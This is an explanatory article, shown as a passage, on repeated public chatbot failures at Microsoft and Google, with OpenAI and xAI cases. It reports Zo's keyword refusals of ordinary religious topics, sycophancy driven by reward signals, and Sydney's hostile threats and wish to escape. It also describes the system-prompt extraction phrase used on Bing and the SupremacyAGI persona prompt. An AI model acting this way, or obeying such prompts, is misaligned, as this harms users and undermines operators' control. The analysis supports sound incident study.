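# Repeat public chatbot failures at the same AI company

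## How a chatbot's behavior is set, and what counts as a repeat failure

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Technology companies have released chatbots to the public since the mid-2010s, and five of them (Microsoft, Google, xAI, OpenAI and Meta) have each had more than one widely reported failure. A repeat failure is a public failure that has something in common with an earlier one at the same company: the behavior people saw, the technical cause, or a check the company did not run beforehand. Telling these apart requires knowing roughly how a chatbot works. It consists of several layers controlled by different people, although from outside it looks like one product with one personality.

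### The layers of a chatbot

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. That text is the first influence on the chatbot's behavior and the source of its language, its general knowledge, and many of its prejudices and errors.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers people. OpenAI describes the procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its post-mortem on an April 2025 ChatGPT update. A post-mortem is a company's published account of what went wrong, why, and what it will change. Staff first train the model on good answers written by people or other models. They then give it prompts, score its responses with reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One signal may score correctness, another safety, and another whether users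 liked the answer. The relative weight of the signals also affects the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

Several other layers change what goes into the trained model or comes out of it, without changing the model itself. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Because it is plain text, an edit takes effect almost immediately. According to TechCrunch's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (2025), someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on a Wednesday morning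 in May 2025, and its strange replies about "white genocide" began the same day.

Many chatbots also search the web or a set of files and add what they find to the model's input. Grounding means tying the answer to those documents, so that the linked sources support it. The company does not write most of the pages, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) points out that untrusted retrieved text can redirect an application even when the text's writer has no direct access to the model. Users can also influence answers through the conversation history, since each new answer depends on what came earlier in the chat. That history can contain warning signs that no single message shows. OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries" to carry such context forward in conversations about self-harm or harm to others.

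An output filter checks the finished answer and can withhold it. Staff also apply written rules, which affect users only through the other layers. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, and the company launched the update despite the rule.

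The speeds in this table are rough, and practice differs between companies.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Does a change survive the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The research team that builds the model | Months, with a new training run | Only if the team reuses the corrected text |
| Post-training and reward signals | The post-training team | Weeks; a return to an earlier version takes about a day | Only if the team reuses the signals or the data |
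| System prompt | Any employee with access to the live settings | Minutes to hours | Only if someone copies the text across |
| Retrieved documents | The search team, and anyone who publishes a page | Continuously | Yes, since the pages exist apart from the model |
| Conversation history | The user, within limits that the product team sets | With every message | No, unless the product stores memories of the user |
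| Output filters | Product and safety engineers | Hours to weeks | Only if engineers connect the filter to the new model |
| Written rules | Policy, legal and senior staff | A day for the text, far longer for its effect | The text does; staff must train and test for its effect again |

Companies tend to start with the layers they can change fastest. OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic update on a Friday and edited the system prompt late on Sunday night. On Monday it began a rollback (returning the live product to its earlier version), which took around 24 hours. The prompt edit reduced the harm in the meantime but did not change the reward signals.

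A harmless case shows how long a mistake in the slower layers can last. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblins in metaphors by the company's models. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Staff eventually traced the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew at nearly the same relative pace in training samples without the Nerdy instructions, and text containing goblins turned up in the data for training a later model. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and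 filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and goblins reappeared in its answers, so staff had to add an instruction against them to the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Fixes do not easily carry over from one chatbot to the next. Suppose a company's bot keeps producing a racial slur and engineers install a filter that blocks the word. The filter hides the word from users but does not make the model less likely to produce it. A few years later, another team builds a successor on a different model with different software. The old filter has no effect on the new bot unless someone connects it. Even then, it blocks only the old word, and the new model may offend in ways that nobody has listed.

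A chatbot's underlying system can change while its name stays the same, so the name is not a reliable guide to how its behavior is set. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the handbook of a public archive of reported AI harms, Atherton and McGregor (2026) warn researchers not to assume that a system from 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. Changes can also happen much faster. OpenAI published tests comparing ChatGPT's default model as of August 15, 2025, with the updated one it launched on October 3. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* reported that the updated product also sends sensitive exchanges to safer models. A single conversation may therefore involve more than one model.

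### Three senses of "repeat"

Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, in 2023 both made news with hostile messages. This is a repeat in outward behavior, which is what outsiders see first, although the two bots ran on very different technology.

The same technical cause can produce failures that look unrelated. In February 2025, Grok ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and in May it brought up South Africa in replies about other subjects. TechCrunch reported that xAI blamed each failure on an unauthorized change to the bot's instructions.

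When a company misses the same check again, it is harder to see from outside, but it is probably the best evidence on whether the company has learned. Models change every few months, while the procedure for releasing them can stay in place for years. OpenAI's flattery and goblin failures look different, but in both cases a reward signal favored something nobody had meant to reward, and no test caught the result before release. The comparison is limited, since OpenAI had an obvious reason to test for flattery but not for goblins.

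A fix can also overcorrect and cause the opposite failure. The two behaviors differ, but the same check may have been missing both times.

The AI Incident Database uses a stricter category, the "variant", which Atherton and McGregor define as a distinct incident with the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. Few pairs of chatbot failures years apart could meet all of those conditions, because the system will usually have changed in between. The looser senses of "repeat" can include such pairs, as long as anyone who calls something a repeat says which sense they mean.

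### Four questions for each incident

Whether a company learned from a failure comes down to four questions:

1. What cause did the company name? Its own account is often the only one available. Atherton and McGregor note that primary sources can be authoritative about what an institution did and still be self-protective about responsibility. A company can name a true cause and leave out why nothing stopped it.
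2. What did the company change? The layer matters here, since an edited prompt and a retrained model have very different prospects of lasting.
3. Did it add a check that would have caught the failure? The check might be a behavior evaluation, a test before release of how a model acts and not of how capable it is. It might also be a launch gate, a check that can stop a release when the model fails it.
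4. Did the next failure pass through the same gap?

OpenAI was forthcoming about the sycophancy in its April 2025 update. It attributed the problem to a combination of training changes, though it called this an early assessment, and restored the previous model. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users who tried the update liked it. It later said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over behavior problems even when user tests look good. On paper, these commitments directly address what went wrong, but only later releases can show whether they prevent a repeat.

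### Two theories of why lessons fade

The third question relies on a distinction drawn by Chris Argyris, who taught at Harvard. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982), a reprint of a 1977 article, Argyris wrote that an organization learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors. His example of single-loop learning is a thermostat that turns the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees without changing the setting. Double-loop learning would require a thermostat that could question the setting. He argued that most learning in organizations is single-loop, and that correcting errors becomes much harder when it means re-examining an objective or getting someone into trouble. He had advised a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals and insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial system would fix this. A year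 later some errors were gone, but the harder ones were hidden in the new system. In these terms, OpenAI's rollback was single-loop. Its promise to let testers' doubts block a launch changed the rule for releasing models, which has the form of double-loop learning. But Argyris also distinguished the theories people say govern their actions from the ones that actually do, and a promise in a post-mortem is only a stated theory until a launch tests it.

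In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different process, in which people stop treating a warning as a warning. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after an O-ring seal in a booster rocket failed. NASA had known of trouble with the seals for years. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers added heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan's book describes a recurring cycle in which NASA saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and then launched. She called this the normalization of deviance. She had expected to find managers breaking rules, but she told Times Higher Education that their actions were "completely consistent with NASA rules". They and the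 engineers had arrived at a view of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

The equivalent at a chatbot company would be a known weakness that ships in release after release and comes to seem tolerable because it draws little bad press. One launch over testers' doubts does not establish such a pattern. Vaughan also had NASA's internal documents and the interviews that a presidential commission used. People who study AI companies from outside seldom have comparable evidence, so when they say a company has normalized deviance, they are usually inferring it.

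### Why counting headlines misleads

Reported failures can increase even when a chatbot fails less often, so judging companies by a simple count can mislead. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Over part of the same period, ChatGPT's audience grew from 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* of spring 2025, to roughly 800 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Suppose a failure affects one user in a million each week. With 500 million users, that makes 500 cases. If the company halves the rate and grows to 800 million users, 400 cases remain, but with more reporters covering chatbots, the number of headlines could easily go up.

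The totals also depend heavily on method. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Part of the gap may come from double counting. The monitor groups news within a four-day window, so one incident can split into several entries when coverage goes on for months, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The AI Incident Database has a different bias, because its definition of an incident usually excludes an incorrect chatbot answer that nobody relies on, even if the answer gets bad press.

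The number of articles attached to an incident doesn't measure how much attention it drew. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that a single prolific contributor often submits most of them, and one such contributor described stopping when new articles had nothing to add or when time ran out. Percentages calculated from a catalog can also depend on its sources. Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 24% of the 336 records in their registry where a generative AI system had itself acted, but the share was 40% when the ten largest sources were excluded. They treat the share as a reflection of how cases reached them, not as a measure of risk.

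Counts of chatbot failures lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Aviation uses passenger miles, and the AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) attempts something similar for AI, using miles driven in California as the base for self-driving cars and Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of attention. For chatbots the natural base would be conversations, but no company regularly publishes failures per conversation. OpenAI has come closest. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, it estimated that an update had cut replies falling short of its own standards by 65% in difficult mental health conversations. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or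 mania, which The Decoder calculated as about 560,000 people. The 65% covers only one kind of conversation, graded on OpenAI's own definitions, and the 0.07% describes the users' condition rather than the bot's errors.

This gap affects rankings of companies most. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, and OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. These companies also have very large audiences and many products. Whether a company added a missing test after a failure reflects its release process, regardless of how many people use the product.

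## Microsoft: user influence on the bot, from Tay to Sydney

Microsoft has the longest public record of chatbot failures among the five companies, and in most of its cases users got the bot to give replies that its designers did not want. They did this with Tay in 2016 partly by changing what the bot had learned, and with Sydney in 2023 within a single conversation, using a model that did not learn from its users.

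### Tay and the "repeat after me" function

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The bot imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman. Users could influence it by typing "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever came next. Tay also used people's responses to refine its conversational model, according to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

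The repeat function posts one user's words from a Microsoft account but leaves the bot otherwise unchanged, so engineers can fix it by removing the function. Learning from users is a different weakness and is harder to contain, because what one person types can later appear in an answer to someone else.

A few hours after Tay's release, someone posted a link to its account on 4chan, a message board known for trolling, and urged readers to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. According to an account archived in the AI Incident Database, they used the repeat function heavily. A press report from the time, also in the database, found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copies of what users had told it to post. But not all were copies. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from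 Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism".

Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. By then the bot had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or roughly 100 a minute, far more than any staff could have read before they went out.

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, published an apology titled *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), in which he directly accepted responsibility. Lee wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. It had prepared for many types of abuse but made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not say what the vulnerability was. The repeat function probably accounts for most of the worst tweets, but the apology gives no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from learning.

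Lee said the tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which suggests that most testers were cooperative. Cooperative testers will not discover what a few hundred hostile users can do together. Lee also argued that AI developers need to "iterate with many people and often in public forums", an argument Microsoft made again seven years later.

He promised to bring Tay back only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* records that five days later, on March 30, Microsoft accidentally re-released the bot while testing it, and that it posted drug-related tweets before the company shut it down again. This was a mistake in handling a test version and reveals little about Tay's design, but it meant that the same bot was the first thing to reach the public after the apology.

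### XiaoIce as grounds for confidence

Microsoft's confidence in Tay came partly from China, where it already ran a chatbot called XiaoIce. Lee wrote that XiaoIce had an audience of about 40 million people and that its success had led the company to wonder whether a similar bot would work in a very different culture. Microsoft hoped Tay would replicate that success, according to another press report in the AI Incident Database.

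XiaoIce was a weaker precedent for Tay than its number of users suggested. It ran on Chinese platforms, where censors and the platforms' own staff remove much hostile and political speech. Twitter in 2016 had much looser controls and many users who enjoyed breaking things. If none of XiaoIce's forty million users had tried a coordinated attack, its popularity with them was poor evidence of how a bot would withstand one.

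In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce from its messaging service QQ after users shared a reply in which the bot said its "China dream" was to go to America. Few people in the United States would have found that reply offensive. What counts as a failure depends on the audience, which is one more reason a bot's good record in one country is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

### Zo and the refusal of whole topics

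Tay's replacement, Zo, appeared in December 2016, first on the messaging app Kik. Microsoft had made it much more cautious than Tay. Zo refused to discuss politics or religion, and changed the subject or scolded users who persisted.

The best evidence that this was overcorrection comes from a 2018 Quartz article by Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, a writer who had long chatted with the bot. She tried similar messages with and without a sensitive word. Zo replied with sympathy when she wrote that she was being bullied, but when she wrote that she was being bullied for being Muslim, it answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Mentions of the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah set off refusals even when the message was neutral or friendly, while Christianity was an acceptable subject. Zo's refusals evidently depended on particular words and took little account of what the user meant,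 so they most affected the groups that Tay had insulted.

Zo turned away people who had done nothing wrong, and its blocks still occasionally let through the kind of offensive remark they were meant to prevent. In 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that the bot had called the Quran "very violent" in a conversation about health care.

Microsoft's choice had some merit. Zo ran until 2019 without a scandal on the scale of Tay's, and refusing to discuss religion at all is an easy rule to adopt for a bot aimed at young people. But a list of forbidden topics does not show how a bot behaves with a persistent, hostile user on a topic outside the list.

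Six years before the new Bing, Microsoft had evidence that some people will talk to a chatbot for a very long time. When it introduced Zo, it reported that the longest conversation so far had run to 1,229 turns (a turn is one message from the user and one reply) and lasted nearly ten hours, and it presented this as a success.

### Bing Chat and the leaked instructions

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft (2023) launched a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chat feature and called it an "AI copilot for the web". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the same week. The Verge reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft had planned its event for late February and moved it up a couple of weeks to counter Bard.

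Bing Chat had little in common with Tay technically. It ran on GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI that was not yet public, and it based its answers on web searches. It did not retrain itself on what users typed.

Users nevertheless found ways around its instructions within days. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told the bot to ignore its previous instructions and print the beginning of the document above, and it printed its system prompt, which Microsoft calls the metaprompt. *Bing* (Willison, 2023), a round-up of the first week by the software developer Simon Willison, covers the leak. The prompt gave the bot's code name as Sydney, told it not to disclose that name, and described its rules as confidential and permanent. Microsoft later confirmed that the rules were genuine. The trick works because the model receives the company's instructions and the user's message as one stretch of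 text. Training makes the model likely to give the company's instructions more weight, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had also published the rules, then asked the bot what it knew about him. It searched the web, found his posts about the leak, and called him a threat to its security and privacy. One reply to him included the line "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", which Willison used as his headline. Bing Chat had no means of harming anyone, so the danger was in how such a reply might affect someone who took it seriously. The case also shows that one user could still affect later conversations without any live learning, because the bot could retrieve what people had written about it online.

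A longer exchange made the front page of the New York Times. The columnist Kevin Roose talked to Bing Chat for two hours and asked it, among other things, about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that the bot's replies included claims that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved Roose, and that he was not happily married. Roose wrote that the conversation had left him "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", as quoted in an earlier Fortune article by Mollman.

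### How a fixed model drifts

A conversation can change how a model responds even though the model does not learn from it, because the conversation becomes part of the model's input. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on the product's safety work, the system sends the model the user's new message, the recent conversation history, the metaprompt and the top search results at each turn. The model's internal settings stay the same, but its input grows with every exchange and contains more and more text that the user and the bot have written.

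If the metaprompt is 600 words long and each turn adds 150 words, the metaprompt makes up two thirds of the combined text after two turns and one sixth after 20. These fractions only roughly indicate the metaprompt's influence, which does not depend simply on word count. But a language model produces likely continuations, and a long, emotional argument is likely to continue in the same way. Each hostile reply also becomes part of the next input, which makes another hostile reply more probable.

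Microsoft gave a similar explanation a week after the launch in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first seven days of testing. It reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give responses outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The company added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it.

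Conversation length plausibly explains what happened with Roose, but it only partly explains the other failures. It cannot be the whole cause if a hostile web page or a single provoking question can start the same process much earlier. The post also reported that users had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. As with OpenAI's sycophantic update two years later, a good average rating did not rule out a serious failure, because most people who rate a search answer have not had a long, hostile conversation with the chatbot.

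### The turn limits and how fast they rose

On February 17 Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. Users had to clear the context at the end of each session, which interrupted the loop described above because the next conversation started without the old text.

Microsoft justified the cap by saying that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. At that rate, a million conversations would still include 10,000 of that length. Four days later, in a post reproduced on a Windows forum, Microsoft wrote that internal testing would not typically find such "long and intricate chat sessions", and that this was why it was testing in the open with a limited set of people. By then many of those people were asking for longer chats again, and in the same post Microsoft began to relax the limits.

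| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| March 14 (date of report) | 15 | 150 |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

The dates come from company announcements and the trade press. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) gives the February steps, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reports the increase confirmed on March 4. The later dates appear in Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn limits*, Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023), Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit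 to 30*.

Within four weeks, the session limit was back at 15, the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, and by June it was 30. During those four weeks, the company also laid off its ethics and society team.

The increases look less reckless because the cap was only one of several fixes. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* describes a change in how the system tagged its input, which helped the model tell apart the user's messages, the search content and its own earlier replies. This addressed the confusion Microsoft had named as a cause. Microsoft also let users choose between precise, balanced and creative tones and planned a counter to show how much of a session remained. The limits rose sixfold without a second scandal like the Roose conversation, which is some evidence that the other changes worked.

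Bing also became much more evasive for a time. Mollman noted that it answered questions about its feelings or about Sydney with some version of "I prefer not to continue this conversation". These replies resemble Zo's refusals, although Microsoft moved away from them faster with Bing.

### The complaints from India

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that faults like the ones Roose had seen "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Within days, readers found that a user had already encountered them.

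On November 23, 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta wrote to Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. She said it became rude after she compared it to a robot named Sofia. When she told it she might report it, it replied that nobody would listen to her or believe her, and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not independently confirm the replies but found them similar to those users received in February. Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic about current AI, publicized the thread in his newsletter. The forum has since gone offline, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

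Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found another complaint in which a user said the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered on the forum did not seem to know which product the users meant. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, had just written on Twitter that a year of trials in several markets had brought "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later conceded that his staff seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

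Microsoft said, accurately but incompletely, that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. In June 2024, Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he had been told that the 2022 tests in India used an early GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had also been told that Microsoft ran those tests without approval from the deployment safety board, which the two companies had set up to review new models for major risks before release. By his account, the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

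Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he reversed himself and said that Bing had run a small test that "mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but gave approval later. It is unclear whether Gupta was talking to that version or an older one.

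OpenAI also seems to have had doubts. Warren, in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI staff had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, because reducing the strange and inaccurate answers might take time. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had advised against the Indian test. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the incident there as "kind of completely ignored". Several of these accounts call for some caution because they come from people who had left OpenAI with grievances about its attitude to safety, but Microsoft's reversal confirms the central point about the missing review.

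### Copilot and "SupremacyAGI"

Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in late 2023. In February 2024, users shared a prompt that told Copilot its new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required people to worship it, then asked to keep calling it Copilot. In some replies, the bot adopted the SupremacyAGI persona. The technology site Futurism collected examples in which it claimed to control the world's devices and demanded obedience. Microsoft told Futurism that this was "an exploit, not a feature" and that it had added precautions.

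This repeats Sydney's outward behavior, but it took fewer turns because the user's first message already contained the whole fiction. The language model continued that fiction as it would if someone had asked for a story. A limit on turns would not have prevented it. Most people who pasted the prompt knew what they were likely to get, so the harm was probably small.

A second case from the same week is harder to dismiss. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked Copilot whether he should end his life. Copilot first encouraged him not to, then suggested that he might have nothing to live for. Microsoft told Bloomberg that people had deliberately crafted such prompts to get around its safety systems. Fraser denied using any tricks. His messages do show him steering the exchange, but a distressed person may also press a chatbot in ways that look adversarial to the company.

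A complaint later in 2024 concerned Copilot's description of Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Nobody had provoked the false claim. It came from how Copilot combined web pages about him, so the case belongs with failures of grounding.

### Whether Microsoft learned to test hostile conversations

Microsoft did apply one narrow technical lesson from Tay. Bing Chat did not learn live from the public, so thousands of people teaching it slurs could not have changed the model that everyone else used. Mollman reports that Scott, on the Hard Fork podcast, called Tay a catalyzing event and said that the company had had to solve its problems to avoid "similar sort of mistakes".

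Microsoft attributed its chatbot failures to a coordinated attack in 2016, unusually long sessions in 2023, and an exploit in 2024. These explanations are accurate but incomplete, because they all describe uncommon user behavior without explaining why nobody at the company had tried the same things first.

The testing record for Bing is better than that pattern suggests. Microsoft says it began red teaming GPT-4, which means having experts try to make the system fail, in the late summer of 2022, and that it also red teamed the Bing product before the preview. It also built an automated test for harmful content, in which one program played the user in simulated conversations with Bing and GPT-4 labeled the results. This test evaluated Bing's behavior across conversations, not only in single answers.

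Microsoft's account of its testing with simulated conversations has limited value as an answer to Sydney. Microsoft does not say how long the conversations were or whether the method existed before launch. Its examples of the harms covered by the new measures are jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), harmful content and ungrounded content. A chatbot that tells a married man to leave his wife might pass tests for all three. Microsoft also writes that it learned about drift in very long chats "during the preview period", which implies that it had either not looked for the problem in earlier tests or not recognized it.

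Microsoft's defenders can fairly say that Sydney was a different technology from Tay, and that nobody had much experience releasing such a model to the public. Brad Smith, the company's president, said that its teams had studied the potential harms before release and that much of this work was unprecedented, which Matsakis includes as a counterpoint to her own argument. The preview also had a waiting list, and Microsoft changed the product daily. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes this remark to criticize the practice. The Decoder offered a more sympathetic argument that large models may only realize their benefits if companies develop them together with society, in which case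 Microsoft may have been right to launch.

The argument about different technology is good when applied to the model but weaker when applied to testing, because strangers will provoke a chatbot however it works. Matsakis makes roughly this point when she forgives executives for missing a few forum posts but not for forgetting that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them. Microsoft could have tested for this at trivial cost by paying ten people to insult Bing for two hours each.

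The Indian complaints partly support the defense of the limited preview. Testing with the public did find the fault, eleven weeks early. But the complaint went to a support forum where the representative did not recognize the product, and the executive in charge believed there had been no complaints. A company that relies on users to find faults its own testers cannot needs someone who reads their complaints and can delay a launch because of them. Microsoft had a joint safety board for that purpose but ran the 2022 test without asking it first.

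## Google: launch checks and prompt rewriting, from Bard to Gemini images

Google's first two widely reported chatbot failures did not depend on hostile users. In February 2023 the company advertised its chatbot Bard with an example answer that Google had chosen and that turned out to be false. A year later Bard's successor, Gemini, produced historically false pictures of people in response to ordinary requests. Google could probably have found either problem with a few minutes of checking.

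### Bard's answer about the Webb telescope

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, in *An important next step on our AI journey*, a post by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, and drew on information from the web. Pichai suggested using Bard, among other uses, to explain discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old. A short animated advertisement on Twitter showed Bard doing this. Its answer included the claim that the telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system.

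Astronomers had an image of an exoplanet, a planet outside our solar system, long before Webb launched in 2021. According to NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010), the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first one in 2004, and a year of further observations confirmed that the object was a planet. Webb's first exoplanet image came in September 2022. The Hubble telescope had already taken some from space, as UC Santa Cruz (2022) noted when its astronomers presented Webb's image. IFLScience suggested that Bard had confused headlines about Webb's first exoplanet image with the first such image by any telescope. This is plausible, since "its first" and "the first" appear in very similar sentences.

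Quartz credits the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay with spotting the mistake. Reuters and New Scientist then reported it, hours before Google presented Bard at an event in Paris on February 8. Chris Harrison, an astronomer at Newcastle University, replied to the advertisement, "Why didn't you fact check this example before sharing it?"

Harrison's question concerns the advertisement more than the model. Language models often made mistakes of this kind, and no amount of testing would have removed them all. But an advertisement contains one fixed answer, which employees choose and can read before publishing it. Social media users quickly noted that Google could have checked the claim by Googling it, according to Michigan Public's *Google shares drop $100 billion after its new AI chatbot makes a mistake* (2023). A fact-check would have caught the error regardless of the model's quality, though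 a better model would have been less likely to make it.

A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week" with a program for trusted testers, as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*. The testers were selected people outside the company who would use Bard before the public could. But Pichai had already announced the program two days earlier, and the spokesperson's promise to hold answers to "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness" repeated a sentence from his post word for word. So the statement added no new check, and it did not mention advertisements.

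By March 21, when Pichai sent employees another memo about Bard, about 80,000 of them had helped test it, along with 10,000 trusted testers, according to Newsio (2023). Some employees had also warned against releasing it. Testing on this scale can reveal what kinds of errors a model makes, but a marketing team can't use it to determine whether a particular sentence is true.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

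The error became famous largely because the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about $100 billion on the day of the Paris event. Michigan Public and the South China Morning Post say it was down about 9% at its lowest point during trading, while Quartz says it was down 9% at the close. At midday, Fortune (2023) put the fall at nearly 8% and the company's value at $1.27 trillion, down from $1.35 trillion the week before.

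The fall is a poor measure of what the mistake cost, because investors had other reasons to sell. Microsoft had presented its new Bing the day before, and Google's event disappointed many who had expected a strong reply. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, attributed the sell-off to ChatGPT and to the view that Bard was "playing major catch-up". Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said Google had been scrambling for weeks, which led to a rushed announcement and the wrong answer. If he was right, investors were partly reacting to the haste that had let the error through.

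### The Gouda advertisement

Two years later, Google published another advertisement with a false claim from its chatbot. In the Super Bowl commercial, Gemini wrote a product description for a shop called the Wisconsin Cheese Mart. The description stated that Gouda accounted for 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption. Ivanova (2025), in *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google’s Gemini AI contained a whopper of a mistake*, notes that Gouda is popular but does not come close to that share.

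This time the model had apparently not invented the claim. The shop's owner told WPR that the figure came from another website. TechRadar's *Google fumbles Gemini Super Bowl ad's cheese statistic* quotes a reply on X that defended the figure by saying multiple sites carried it. Google removed the figure before the game and said it had followed the owner's suggestion.

The technical causes may well have differed, since Bard probably garbled a true report and Gemini repeated a false one. But both times, nobody confirmed the factual claim before putting it in an advertisement. Gemini's error also shows the limit of Google's 2023 promise of "groundedness", since an answer can match its source and still be wrong.

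### Gemini's pictures of people

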